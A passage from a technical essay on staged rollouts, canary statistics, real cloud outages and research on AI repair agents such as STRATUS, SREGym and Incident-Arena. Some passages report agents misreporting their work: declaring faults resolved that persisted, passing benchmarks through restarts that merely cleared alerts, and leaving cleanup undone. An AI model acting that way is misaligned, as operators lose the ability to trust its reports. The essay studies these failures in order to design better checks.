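The calculation is simple when both groups receive the same traffic, because the agent only has to look at the failures. If the change is harmless, the next failure is equally likely to occur in either group. If the change has doubled the canary's error rate, the next failure has a two-thirds chance of occurring in the canary. So the ratio starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3 for each failure in the canary and by (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3 for each failure in the control. After *a* failures in the canary and *b* in the control:

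Likelihood ratio = (4/3)^*a* × (2/3)^*b*

Under Wald's rule, the agent rolls back when the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α and accepts the change when the ratio falls to β / (1 − α), where α is the acceptable chance of stopping a harmless change and β is the acceptable chance of missing a harmful one. The fixed test's 5% covered both a canary that looks worse and one that looks better. Here α covers only the first case, so the matching value is 2.5%. With β at 20%, the limits are 32 and 0.205. After 20 failures in the canary and eight in the control, the ratio is about 12 and the test continues. Four more failures, all in the canary, raise the ratio to 39, and the agent rolls back.

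The agent can check this ratio after every request. When the change is harmless, each failure is equally likely to multiply the ratio by 4/3 or by 2/3, which average to 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. The chance that a harmless change ever brings the ratio to 32 is at most one in 32, about 3%, however often the agent checks.

The sequential test also needs fewer requests on average:

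| True effect of the change | Fixed test, requests per group | Sequential test, average requests per group | Average time at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,500 | 12,400 | 2.1 minutes |
| Error rate doubles | 23,500 | 14,500 | 2.4 minutes |

These averages come from Wald's approximation and are slightly low, since the ratio usually jumps a little past the limit. An unlucky run can take longer than the fixed test, so teams normally set a maximum length.

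Stopping early helps most when a fault is severe. The ratio passes 32 once the canary has 13 failures and the control has none. If the new limit broke a fifth of requests, the canary would reach 13 failures in less than a second, and the only delay would be in collecting the measurements. An agent that waited for the fixed test to finish would lose about 4,700 requests.

Both tests assume that failures are independent, but one customer's app may retry the same broken request three times. Those three failures are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. Counting affected customers instead of requests reduces this problem.

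Netflix uses sequential tests for its canaries. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian describe tests that engineers can monitor continuously while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. The tests compare whole distributions, such as viewers' delays before a video starts, so they can detect a change that makes the slowest starts much slower without changing the average. Netflix engineers extended the work in a 2024 series, *Sequential A/B Testing Keeps the World Streaming Netflix*, which also covers counts of events such as playback errors.

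### False alarms add up over many stages

If the health check at each stage has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a good change with 20 stages has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of passing them all. False alarms stop the other 18% of good changes.

Stripe released new versions of its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, which is coincidentally also 18%. Those rollbacks may well have caught real faults. But as paddo points out, Stripe never published how many were false alarms, so the figure can't show how well its checks work.

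Adding more signals also makes a good change more likely to be rejected. A dozen signals at each of 20 stages makes 240 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 1% false-alarm rate, 91% of good changes would fail at least one. Real signals tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but this is still a good reason to follow Google's advice and use only a few.

Keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1% over 20 stages requires a rate of about 0.05% at each stage. Detecting the doubled error rate then takes about 56,000 requests per group instead of 35,000, or nine minutes instead of six at 100 requests a second. A busy service can easily collect that many requests. An agent in the middle of an incident should probably use three or four stages instead, because a false alarm would roll back a working repair.

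A real fault can also lead to the wrong change being stopped. A large company has many changes spreading at once, and when errors rise, somebody has to work out which change is responsible. Microsoft built a program called Gandalf to do this for Azure, its cloud, and Li, Cheng and colleagues describe it in a 2020 paper, *Gandalf*. The program collects failures from across Azure and compares where and when they occur with where and when each change arrived. It treats failures that appear on machines soon after a change reaches them as evidence that the change caused them, and similar failures from before the change arrived as evidence that it didn't. A second step estimates how serious the harm is and decides whether to stop the change. One part of Gandalf works almost in real time, and another searches a longer history for faults that take longer to appear.

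Over 18 months of use in Azure, 92.4% of Gandalf's decisions to stop a change to the systems that run customers' machines were correct. Li and colleagues report that it missed no bad changes to those systems, meaning that none it let through caused a high-impact outage in Azure's computing service. For the systems that manage those machines, 94.9% of its decisions to stop a change were correct, and it caught 99.8% of bad changes. These are strong results, but they cover changes that went through the normal release process, and some of the worst recent outages began outside it.

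### Harm that appears after the wait

A canary can catch only harm that appears while somebody is watching. Suppose a new version of the order service fails to close the database connection after one request in 10,000. Each replica handles 50 requests a second, so it loses a connection every 200 seconds. During a four-minute canary, a replica loses one of its 80 connections, which nobody would notice. It has lost 18 after an hour and all 80 after 4.4 hours. Amazon's 12-hour wait would catch this leak, but its one-hour wait might not, unless somebody was tracking the number of open connections.

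The delay between change and failure was much shorter in the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025. A sequence of settings changes, processed by two different versions of Microsoft's management software, produced data that the servers couldn't handle safely. The data went out in stages, with a health check at each. InfoQ (2025) quotes Microsoft's first review, which blamed protection mechanisms that should have blocked the change. The fuller account by Tiwari and colleagues explains that every health check ran and passed. The servers loaded the new settings and reported success, then crashed later while clearing away the old settings in the background, when the new ones had already been released everywhere.

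Because the check ended too early, the rollout counted as successful, and the bad settings also replaced the "last known good" copy that Front Door uses for automatic rollback. A safer system would label a version "last known good" only after it had run for some time, and would keep several older versions. Microsoft's engineers can now return to any earlier copy with a single click.

Recovery was slow because the crash took down each server's master process, and a defect then discarded the server's saved settings. Rebuilding those settings for hundreds of thousands of customers took about 4.5 hours (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Azure Front Door*).

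Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits, so a customer's change took about 45 minutes to reach every site. It also made faults appear sooner. The servers now finish all the work on new settings, including the clean-up, before they report success, so this kind of fault should appear within ten seconds at every stage. Each server also has a separate process, called the Food Taster, which loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. In a January 2026 drill, engineers gave the Food Taster deliberately faulty settings. It crashed as intended, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customer traffic was unaffected. By March, Microsoft had cut the time to reach every site from 45 minutes to about 20.

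### Users the canary never meets

Some faults affect so few requests that a small canary rarely receives one. Suppose the new version of the order service breaks every purchase made with a gift card, and one request in 10,000 is such a purchase. The canary receives one every 100 seconds, or two or three during a four-minute test. If all of them fail, the overall error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, an increase that takes 4.6 hours to detect.

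Counting gift-card purchases separately solves most of this. Three failures out of three are very unlikely when the normal failure rate is one in a thousand, so five minutes of data would be enough. Amazon's requirement for a minimum number of requests to a particular function works similarly. But somebody has to think of the category beforehand, and an agent that has written a repair may not be able to identify which customers the repair affects.

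The choice of canary users can widen the gap. The network company Cloudflare releases changes in one of its systems to free customers first, which protects paying customers from obvious faults. But this first stage may never test features that only paying customers use, which is presumably one reason to continue in stages afterward.

### Damage to something both groups share

Because all the replicas share one database, two replicas with the higher connection limit will look better than the control even if the database is struggling. The danger grows with each stage:

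| Replicas with the new limit | Requests a second they handle | Most connections the service can open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,060 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10,600 |
| 66 | 3,300 | 11,980 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 16,000 |

Suppose the database slows down badly once it has 11,000 busy connections. The first two stages pass. At the third, the canary and the control slow down together, so comparing them may show no difference. Google's chapter therefore also recommends absolute limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service. Here the agent should stop if the database's response time passes a set value, regardless of how the two groups compare. It should also add a stage between 66 and 200 replicas, because going directly from 66 to 200 allows 4,020 more connections.

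Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes two incidents on consecutive days in September 2026 that involved this kind of damage. On 29 September, a planned release in Sweden cleared the caches of one internal service at the busiest time of day. Defects in how that service read its caches made the problem worse, and it began sending about 20 times the normal traffic to a second service, which many of Microsoft's AI products depended on. The second service checked its own health by connecting to a database. When it ran out of network connections, its copies failed the check and restarted, leaving fewer to carry the load. Customers had trouble for almost six hours, and engineers traced the extra traffic to the release only after service had recovered. They had reviewed recent changes to the failing service, but the harmful change was in the first.

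The next day, Azure resumed updates to network gateways after a temporary ban expired. The updates were supposed to spread gradually, but a large number had built up and restarted together, overloading the service that supplied the gateways with their settings. Some gateways come in pairs so that one can work while the other updates. Azure marked the first of a pair as healthy before it had recovered its routes, then began updating the second, so some customers lost their connection altogether. A staged release that treats a running component as ready to carry traffic can take both halves of a redundant system out of service.

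### Changes that go around the stages

According to Cloudflare (2025), its outage of 18 November 2025 began with a permissions change that engineers were gradually releasing to a group of database machines. The change made a second set of tables visible to one query, which then returned duplicate rows. The query didn't specify a database because only one had been visible to it before.

Every five minutes, Cloudflare used the query to build a file that helped its network recognise automated traffic. The file normally listed about 60 features. The duplicates raised the number above 200, the limit for the software on Cloudflare's servers, and on the newer version of that software the resulting error made requests fail. Cloudflare sent the file to its entire network within minutes, with no canary, because attackers change their methods quickly and the company wanted to respond just as fast.

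The gradual database update made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated machine and a good one otherwise, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers first suspected an attack. Errors began at 11:28 UTC. The engineers stopped the bad file at 14:24, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything had recovered by 17:06.

The staged rollout had protected the database machines but not the file they produced. A canary for the file would have added very little time. The failures were so frequent that a sequential test on 1% of the network would probably have detected them within seconds of the servers loading the file, and even a one-minute wait would have fitted easily into the five-minute cycle.

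Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that releases settings and data files gradually, monitors health and rolls back automatically. Cloudflare now uses it for most internal settings changes. The company has also changed its servers to keep using the old file if they can't read a new one. If the November file went out today, Cloudflare expects the system would catch it before more than a small percentage of traffic was affected. In 2020, Amazon was already sending settings and feature flags through the same staged process as code.

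People can bypass the stages too. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before its larger outage, Azure Front Door's protection system correctly blocked some faulty customer data. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck data by hand, which let it bypass the protection and reach live servers. About 6% of service in Europe and 16% in Africa became unavailable. Microsoft now sends clean-up work through the same stages as any other change. Agents need this rule at least as much as engineers do, because removing a stuck item is the sort of routine job a company would give an agent.

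Given these gaps, staging prevents only some incidents. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. This is one company's estimate of its own practice, but it fits the cases above, in which the trouble often began outside the change being monitored.

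### Whether long waits will become a bottleneck

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that fixed waits and standard canaries will hold companies back as AI increases the number of changes. They want the pace of each release to depend on the evidence, with automated checks sensitive enough to measure health "at machine speed". They give no results yet, so the arithmetic is the best available test of their argument.

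On a busy service, the comparison is fast enough to allow frequent releases. A team that releases 40 times a day has 36 minutes for each release on average. At the order service, detecting a doubled error rate takes four minutes with two replicas, 24 seconds with 20, and seven seconds with 66, so all three stages together need less than five minutes of data.

On a service that receives only 100 requests a second, a 1% canary gets one a second and needs 6.5 hours to collect enough of them, which allows fewer than four releases a day. Faster software can't help, because the wait depends on how quickly requests arrive. The team can expose half its users and finish in eight minutes, or it can keep the 1% canary and look only for larger faults, such as an increase to 1% errors, which takes 18 minutes to detect.

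Google's argument is strongest for the long waits meant to catch faults that take time to appear. Amazon lets a new set of changes enter the first step as soon as the previous set moves on, which keeps the sets small. But if a stage holds one set at a time for 12 hours, only two sets can pass through it each day. At 40 changes a day, each set contains 20. If one change in 50 is bad, about a third of the sets will contain at least one bad change, and rolling back those sets also removes their good changes.

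Simply shortening the wait would let the connection leak through. Microsoft's experience with Front Door suggests it is better to find out why a fault takes so long to appear and then make it appear earlier. Doing this let Microsoft more than halve the time it had added after the outage. But it works only for delays that engineers already understand, and before October 2025 nobody at Microsoft knew that the clean-up step could crash the servers.

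A team can also overlap the waiting periods, so that a change advances after a few minutes of good results while the agent keeps watching the earlier stages for hours. Front Door already rechecks the previous stage each time a change advances. Because a slow fault will have reached more of the system by the time it appears, overlapping suits changes that the agent can undo everywhere within seconds, such as a feature flag. A change that takes 42 minutes to undo should still complete the full wait at each stage before advancing.

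## Keeping or undoing a step, then trying again

After an agent measures the effect of a repair, it has to keep the repair or undo it. Undoing it leaves the original fault in place, so the agent then has to try something else. Researchers had automated this cycle by 2008, long before language models could run commands.

### ClearView and its discarded patches

In 2009, Perkins, Kim and colleagues, in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, described ClearView, which repairs Windows programs without their source code and can add or remove a patch while the program runs. It works in five steps:

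1. Learn. ClearView observes normal runs and records rules that always hold, such as "this text is at least one character long".
2. Detect. A monitor stops the program when an attack is about to take control of it, and ClearView records where this happened.
3. Narrow down. ClearView adds checks near that point and waits for the failure to happen twice more. It looks for rules that hold in normal runs but break before the failure.
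4. Patch. ClearView writes candidate patches that force a broken rule to hold. If a length comes out negative, for example, a patch sets it to 1.
5. Judge. ClearView applies the highest-scoring patch. The patch counts as a success if the program then runs for ten seconds without failing or crashing, but it loses that status if the program fails later.

ClearView scores each patch as (*s* − *f*) + *b*, where *s* is the patch's number of successes, *f* is its number of failures, and *b* is a bonus for patches that have never failed. If *b* is 10, a patch with four successes and one failure scores 3, while an untried patch scores 10, so ClearView tries the untried one.

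In February 2008, the US defence research agency DARPA had a security company attack ClearView. The eleven attackers had its source code and its designers' analysis of its weaknesses. They used ten attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser. ClearView blocked all ten by stopping the browser, and for seven it also found a patch that let the browser keep working through the attack. ClearView took an average of 4.9 minutes and 5.4 runs of the browser to find a patch, while developers took an average of 28 days to release a security fix. One attack exploited the same mistake in three places, so ClearView had to find three patches in turn. Perkins and colleagues later got patches for two of the remaining three attacks by changing ClearView's configuration.

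Some candidate patches did nothing or crashed the browser, and ClearView discarded them. In one attack, malicious code tried to replace a function that the browser was about to call. The first patch called a familiar function instead, and the browser still failed. The second skipped the call, and the browser kept running. The attackers then compared the patched and unpatched browsers on 57 ordinary web pages and found no difference. This is good evidence that the patches did no harm, but a patch that skips a function call could still break other pages.

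ClearView's task was easier than repairing a live service. The attackers repeated each attack on request, which gave every patch a clear test. The browser also restarted after each failure, so a bad patch had little lasting effect. A failed repair to a live service can leave wrong settings and missing replicas, so the next attempt starts from a worse state.

### The rule in STRATUS

STRATUS, the repair system by Chen and colleagues, deals with this by undoing failed repairs before it tries again. It divides the work among four agents:

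| Agent | Work | Can it change the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices the failure | No |
| Diagnosis | Looks for the faulty part and the cause | No |
| Mitigation | Plans a repair and runs the commands | Yes |
| Undo | Reverses the commands of a failed repair | Yes |

An ordinary program decides which agent runs next. The undo agent also follows a fixed procedure, although Chen and colleagues are exploring versions in which a language model chooses what to undo.

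STRATUS measures the state of the system, *s*, with a severity score:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × violations + *w*₃ × lost capacity

Alerts are active warnings. Violations are broken service-level agreements, which are promises to customers about speed or availability. Lost capacity is the number of unhealthy machines. Each weight *w* can be any positive number, and a system that is completely down has infinite severity. With weights of 1, 3 and 5, a system with six alerts, one violation and no unhealthy machines scores 6 + 3 + 0 = 9.

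STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a transaction. It records the state, runs the commands, and measures severity again. If the system is still up and severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them all. Chen and colleagues make three assumptions:

- One writer: only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Faithful undo: the undo restores the recorded state exactly.
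- Bounded length: a transaction contains at most 20 commands.

From these they prove that severity between transactions never exceeds its starting value, *b*. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that no later event can break it. At the start, severity equals *b*. Now suppose it is at most *b* at some later point. Three things can happen next:

- An agent reads something. This changes nothing, so severity is still at most *b*.
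- STRATUS completes a transaction and keeps it. The rule allows this only if severity did not rise, so it is still at most *b*.
- STRATUS completes a transaction and undoes it. The system returns exactly to its earlier state, where severity was at most *b*.

The proof doesn't depend on the 20-command limit, which only restricts how complex one repair can be and how long it keeps other writers waiting. Chen and colleagues chose 20 by testing how often agents succeeded under different limits on total steps. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from zero at three steps to 53.5% at ten, and agents gained little after 15. This is a reasonable way to choose a limit that lets agents finish their work, but it doesn't show how much damage 20 commands can do.

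The rule also doesn't guarantee progress, because it keeps changes that leave severity the same. A system can stay at a severity of 15 forever while the agent keeps adding useless changes. If STRATUS kept only changes that lowered severity, it could keep at most 15 before severity reached zero, since the score is a whole number.

### The undo stack and the bad image

The undo stack in STRATUS holds each command and the state it changed. In one example, the agent deletes a pod (roughly, one replica) at 14:10:19, then changes the settings of a service called `geo` twice, at 14:12:24 and 14:12:45. The undo begins at 14:15:41 by reversing the latest change, which returns `geo` to its settings after the first change. Four seconds later it restores the original settings, and at 14:16:01 it restores the pod. Undoing the steps in the opposite order would have left `geo` with the settings from the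 first change.

The undo took 20 seconds, but each change had been live for between three and six minutes. The guarantee doesn't cover this period, as three of the paper's examples show:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision | Severity the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Keep | 12, then 9 |
| Stop a service, upgrade it, restart it | 15, 22, 11 | Keep | 15, then 11 |
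| The same upgrade with a bad image | 15, 24, 30 | Undo | 15, then 15 |

An image is the packaged program that Kubernetes uses to start each replica. In the last row, the agent stops every replica, switches to a faulty image and tries to start three replicas again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Comparing only the first and last values would show no harm, even though customers experienced the higher severity in between.

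The agent can't avoid this by undoing a repair as soon as severity rises, because the good upgrade also passes through 22. It can make the change more gently, such as by replacing a few replicas at a time, and it can set a ceiling on severity during the transaction. A ceiling of 25 would have let the good upgrade finish and triggered the undo as severity climbed toward 30.

The harm also adds up over several attempts. If a failed attempt takes the order service down for three minutes, 1.8 million requests fail. After ten such attempts, 18 million requests have failed, and STRATUS could still have kept its guarantee throughout. A running total would count this harm. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of repair agents, uses one. It multiplies the request rate at each moment by the share of requests that fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds, then adds up the results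 over the whole run.

### What undo added with 2024 models

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures. They also removed its ability to undo, and then its ability to retry:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% (9) | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% (3) | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 |
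| One attempt | 15.4% (2) | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |

Retrying solved only one more problem when the agent had to start from the mess left by its last attempt. When the agent undid that mess first, retrying solved six more. The effect is large, but 13 problems is a small test, and the results were sensitive to other choices. When the researchers raised the model's randomness setting from 0 to 0.2, success fell from 69.2% to 51.3%. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 models, STRATUS solved only 23.1%, even with undo.

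The experiment also seems to have tested a stricter rule than the one in the proof. Chen and colleagues write that STRATUS returns to the original state after an unsuccessful attempt, whereas the rule in the proof would keep an attempt that left severity unchanged. The result therefore supports undoing failed repairs, but provides little evidence on whether the severity score is a good basis for deciding which attempts to keep.

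On ITBench, a second set of simulated failures, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved 50.0% of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2% with the same model. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in eight problems, STRATUS exploited injected faults that disappeared when a pod restarted. They say restarting may not work against real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

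STRATUS had a 50% success rate on ITBench with or without undo, compared with 11.1% when it had only one attempt. Chen and colleagues say this is because restarts rarely leave anything to undo, and the agent could easily notice and correct many of its other mistakes, such as naming an image that didn't exist. They also argue that undo protects against side effects that raise no alert. That may be true, but the severity rule can't detect those side effects either, unless they break a service agreement or make a machine unhealthy.

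### Later tests with 2026 models

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, tested it in *SREGym* with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running the same model. Both agents tried each of 90 problems three times. A program then checked the running system itself, because a restart can clear an alert without fixing the fault. In a second round, the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and recovers.

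| Agent | Repaired, no added disturbances | Repaired, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's lead in the quiet round to undo and retry. But the lead is only about eight runs out of 270, which could easily be chance, and they didn't test STRATUS without undo. Claude Code did nearly as well without the STRATUS undo agent, so undo may matter less for solving the problem with a capable model than it did with GPT-4o. Undo can still reduce the harm from failed attempts, which these success rates don't measure.

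The evidence that retrying helps is better. In the quiet round, STRATUS still repaired the system 61.5% of the time after a wrong diagnosis. It averaged 3.8 attempts in those runs, compared with 1.9 after a correct diagnosis. With disturbances, it averaged only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and repaired the system 44.3% of the time. Clark and colleagues found that it often reached the limit of 30 minutes per problem.

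The most direct test of undo with a 2026 model used files in a working directory, not a live service. Zhuang and colleagues, whose AgentRewind restores an agent's files and context together, collected 50 runs in which an agent had got stuck, made two identical copies of each, and told the agents in both to try a different approach. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that had to continue from where they were.

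Going back too far can throw away good work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents that restarted from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts solved 70.8% of tasks, while agents that just carried on solved 78.7%. AgentRewind, which let the agent choose how far to go back, did better than both. For a live repair, this suggests making each transaction small, so that undoing a bad step doesn't also remove a good one.

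### How many times to retry

STRATUS allows nine retries. On AIOpsLab, it retried at least once on more than 80% of the repair problems and at least five times on more than 30%.

One attempt solved 15.4% of those problems. Repeated attempts aren't independent, because an agent that has failed nine times has probably misunderstood the fault, and its tenth idea may rest on the same misunderstanding. If every attempt had an independent 15.4% chance of success, ten attempts would solve 1 − 0.846¹⁰, or 81%, and the agent would have no reason to give up, since the tenth attempt would be as promising as the first.

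Limiting the number of attempts also treats a harmless attempt like a disastrous one. A limit on total harm would be better. If the agent's attempts could cause at most 100,000 failed requests in total, it could try 100 repairs on a small canary that each caused 1,000 failed requests, but it would have to stop ten seconds into a full outage of the order service. AgentRewind's tests used another sensible limit, which ended a run when the same check had failed five times in a row. This stops an agent that is making no progress but lets one that is solving a long problem in stages continue.

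Retrying a single command carries a separate risk of repeating its effect, because the first attempt may have succeeded even though its confirmation was lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. Agents that simply tried again repeated the effect in 53.3% of trials. Attaching a unique reference to each request prevented duplicates in the three services that checked it, but the other nine did not check it, so the overall rate fell only to 45.4%.

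The main experiment used two small models, but Sah and colleagues found the same weakness in recovery when they tested larger commercial ones. Retrying was much safer when the connection failed before the command took effect. In those trials, agents that could do the task under normal conditions caused no duplicates. But an agent often can't tell from the error message whether the command took effect.

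The agent should read the current state before it repeats anything. It can also prefer idempotent commands, such as "set the number of replicas to 220" instead of "add 20 replicas". The agent also has to put the undo entry on the stack before it runs the command. Otherwise, it may treat a successful change as a failure and have no record of how to reverse it.

### Harm that the severity score misses

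The guarantee depends on how well the score measures the system's health. Suppose again that the weights are 1, 3 and 5. Before a repair, the system has six alerts and one violation, which gives 6 + 3 = 9. Afterwards it has one alert, one violation and one lost machine, which gives 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. STRATUS keeps the repair because the score has not risen, but if the five cleared alerts were trivial, losing a machine has left the service worse off.

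Counting problems also ignores how serious each one is. At the order service, the connection limit of 50 lets through 8,333 of the 10,000 requests that arrive each second. There is one latency alert and one violation, so severity is 4. In the bad case, raising the limit to 80 cuts capacity to 6,667 requests a second. The same alert and violation remain, so severity is still 4 and the rule keeps the change, even though the number of requests the service can't handle has doubled from 1,667 to 3,333 a second.

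An agent can even lower the score by doing damage. If it shuts down a faulty component, the alerts about that component may stop. STRATUS partly guards against this when it decides whether to finish, because it also checks that users' requests succeed and that components are healthy. But it uses only the score to decide whether to keep a transaction.

One fix is to give each signal its own limit. The agent might undo any change that loses a machine or raises the share of failed requests by more than 0.1 percentage points, whatever happens to the total. This would catch the lost machine and the overloaded database. But it would also undo some good repairs, such as moving work off a faulty machine, which removes capacity on purpose. The agent could state before it acts that it expects to lose one machine, and the rule could then allow only that loss.

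### Changes the agent did not cause

The proof assumes that severity stays the same while an agent only reads. In a live system, severity can rise from 15 to 40 while the diagnosis agent reads logs, if more customers arrive or another machine fails. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STRATUS has no way to handle several agents writing at once. The one-writer lock also covers only STRATUS's own agents, so it can't stop an engineer or another program from changing the system.

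A more accurate guarantee would be that severity between transactions never exceeds *b* plus whatever outside events have added. If severity starts at 15 and the evening rush adds 6, it can reach 21 even if the agent makes no mistakes. Undoing the agent's change then restores the old settings, but not the old severity.

The rule can't distinguish between these causes. STRATUS may undo a good repair because traffic rose and increased severity, or keep a harmful one because traffic fell. A control group solves much of this, but some changes affect the whole system at once, leaving no control group. In those cases, the agent can undo the change, apply it again, and check whether severity changes each time. This gives better evidence about the cause but exposes customers to a possibly harmful change twice, so it is suitable only when the effects are small and the change can be undone quickly.

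### When the undo is not exact

The proof about failed repairs depends entirely on exact undo, which live systems often can't provide. STRATUS tries to meet this requirement by refusing any command that has no undo and replacing some destructive commands with recoverable ones. It also blocks commands that would wait for typed input. Without this block, 10.5% of GPT-4o's commands would have hung.

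Chen and colleagues admit that these measures are incomplete. They call perfect undo "a practical challenge" when a change affects an application's own data or reaches outside the system, and they say their rules may miss some destructive commands. Even in their own example, STRATUS can recreate the deleted pod from its written description but not the data the pod held in memory.

Longer transactions make an inexact undo more likely. If each command independently has a 99% chance of a clean undo, a three-command repair has a 97% chance and a 20-command repair has an 82% chance. This is a good reason to set the limit well below 20 for live systems. The upgrade in the paper's example needed only three commands.

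Kang and colleagues contrast STRATUS with POLAR, their own program, which searches for undo steps in advance. The two methods would work well together, since a severity score isn't enough to tell beforehand that a step has no undo.

The agent should also check the result of every undo. It can compare the restored settings with the saved ones and measure the health signals again. If the settings don't match, the undo has failed, and the agent should stop even if it has retries left, because another attempt would start from a state that nobody has recorded.

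## Confirming that a repair has worked and will last

An agent may keep a repair that cleared the alert but left the fault in place. Suppose the order service has the connection leak from the canary example, where each replica leaks one connection every 200 seconds and needs only ten for ordinary traffic. When the agent raises the limit from 50 to 80, Kubernetes replaces the replicas, and the new ones start with no leaked connections. The latency alert clears within minutes but returns 3.9 hours after the new replicas start, once 70 of the 80 connections have leaked. If the agent had only restarted the replicas with the old limit, the alert would have returned after 2.2 hours.

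Most alerts fire when one measurement stays beyond a set limit for several minutes. The measurement can recover for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as traffic falling because customers have given up. A restart can also clear the alert without fixing the defect, and Clark and colleagues say this is enough to pass eight of ITBench's repair problems.

One successful test of the service is weak evidence too. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) altered a database task so that a program outside the agent's reach restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs. In each of those 11, a test write had succeeded in the moment before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. Repeating the write for a minute would probably have exposed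 the problem.

### Five checks on a repair

| Check | At the order service | A bad repair it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic stays within bounds for a soak period | Change nothing for half an hour and watch failed orders, latency and open connections | A restart that clears the alert for a few minutes |
| The repair survives a restart | Restart one replica and read its limit again | A limit changed in memory but not in the saved settings |
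| The repair survives the original trigger | Run the nightly sales report that set off the fault | A repair that lasts until the next night |
| The data is intact | Match orders with payments | A retry that charged customers twice |
| Nothing else has changed | Compare all settings with the saved ones | An access rule that the agent loosened along the way |

A soak period is a fixed time in which nobody makes further changes and a program watches the health signals. Its length should depend on how often the fault appears. If an unrepaired fault returns at random, once every *T* minutes on average, the chance that it stays away for a whole soak of *s* minutes is:

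Chance of a quiet soak = e^(−*s*/*T*)

A soak should last about three times the usual gap between failures and run under normal traffic. If a fault returns every ten minutes on average and the repair did nothing, a three-minute soak will still show no failures 74% of the time, compared with only 5% for a 30-minute soak. If the agent makes a repair at three in the morning, the soak should probably run into the next busy period.

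When a fault builds up steadily, it's quicker to watch the quantity that grows than to wait for the failure. With the connection leak, each replica loses three connections in ten minutes. Across 200 replicas, that adds 600 connections to the usual 2,000, which is easy to see long before any customer has trouble.

The restart check is needed because many programs read their settings from a file when they start and then keep them in memory. An agent can change only the copy in memory and see an immediate improvement, but the old value returns at the next restart. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes network repairs with this weakness. The agent should restart one replica first, since restarting all of them at once could cause a new outage.

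Repeating the original trigger can be dangerous in a live system, so an agent can try it on a canary or a test copy. If neither is possible, the incident should stay open until the trigger next occurs naturally.

Data needs its own check because a service can run normally on wrong records. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had already taken effect. The runs came from ten models working in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. In an estimated 24.6% of these cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. The sample was small, with 30 harmful recoveries in 143 cases. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the rest deleted users' data or made a new incorrect entry, such as an order for the wrong product. A rule that looked for repeated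 calls found only 41% of the harm. Comparing the records with what they should be is a better check. At the order service, for example, every completed order should have exactly one payment.

Diagnosing a fault can destroy data. In one InfraBench task, opening a damaged SQLite database too early can discard the log the agent needs to recover the data. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and agent software, the agent made this kind of mistake at least once.

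The comparison of settings should also include temporary changes that the agent never reversed, such as replicas it drained and didn't return to service. InfraBench suggests that agents often leave such changes in place. Across 12 infrastructure tasks, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The three kinds of check came from different mixtures of tasks, and only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the cleanup figure may not apply elsewhere.

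One of those two tasks reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre. Staff had rebuilt a server, but the registry that other machines used to identify it had the wrong key, which blocked clients' traffic. Some agents saw the word "approved" in the registry and stopped without comparing the keys. Others repaired the key but left a neighbouring machine unreachable. The strongest agents restored everything but did not close the incident record. Only one run in 54 closed it. The omission is small, but it can lead the next engineer to look for a fault that has already been fixed.

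### Incident-Arena

Incident-Arena, which Fu and colleagues released in autumn 2026, applies these checks to repairs by recent models. Its 20 tasks cover three applications: 13 use a chat system modelled on Slack, six use the business software ERPNext, and one uses Saleor, an online shop. Each run starts a fresh Kubernetes cluster with planted faults and steady simulated traffic. The agent has an hour to make the repair and declare it complete. It has read-only access to logs and metrics and may change only certain things.

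A run passes only if it gets through two gates:

- Outcome gate: after the agent stops, traffic continues for 180 seconds. The share of requests served, the latency and the error rate must meet bounds that the researchers measured on the healthy system.
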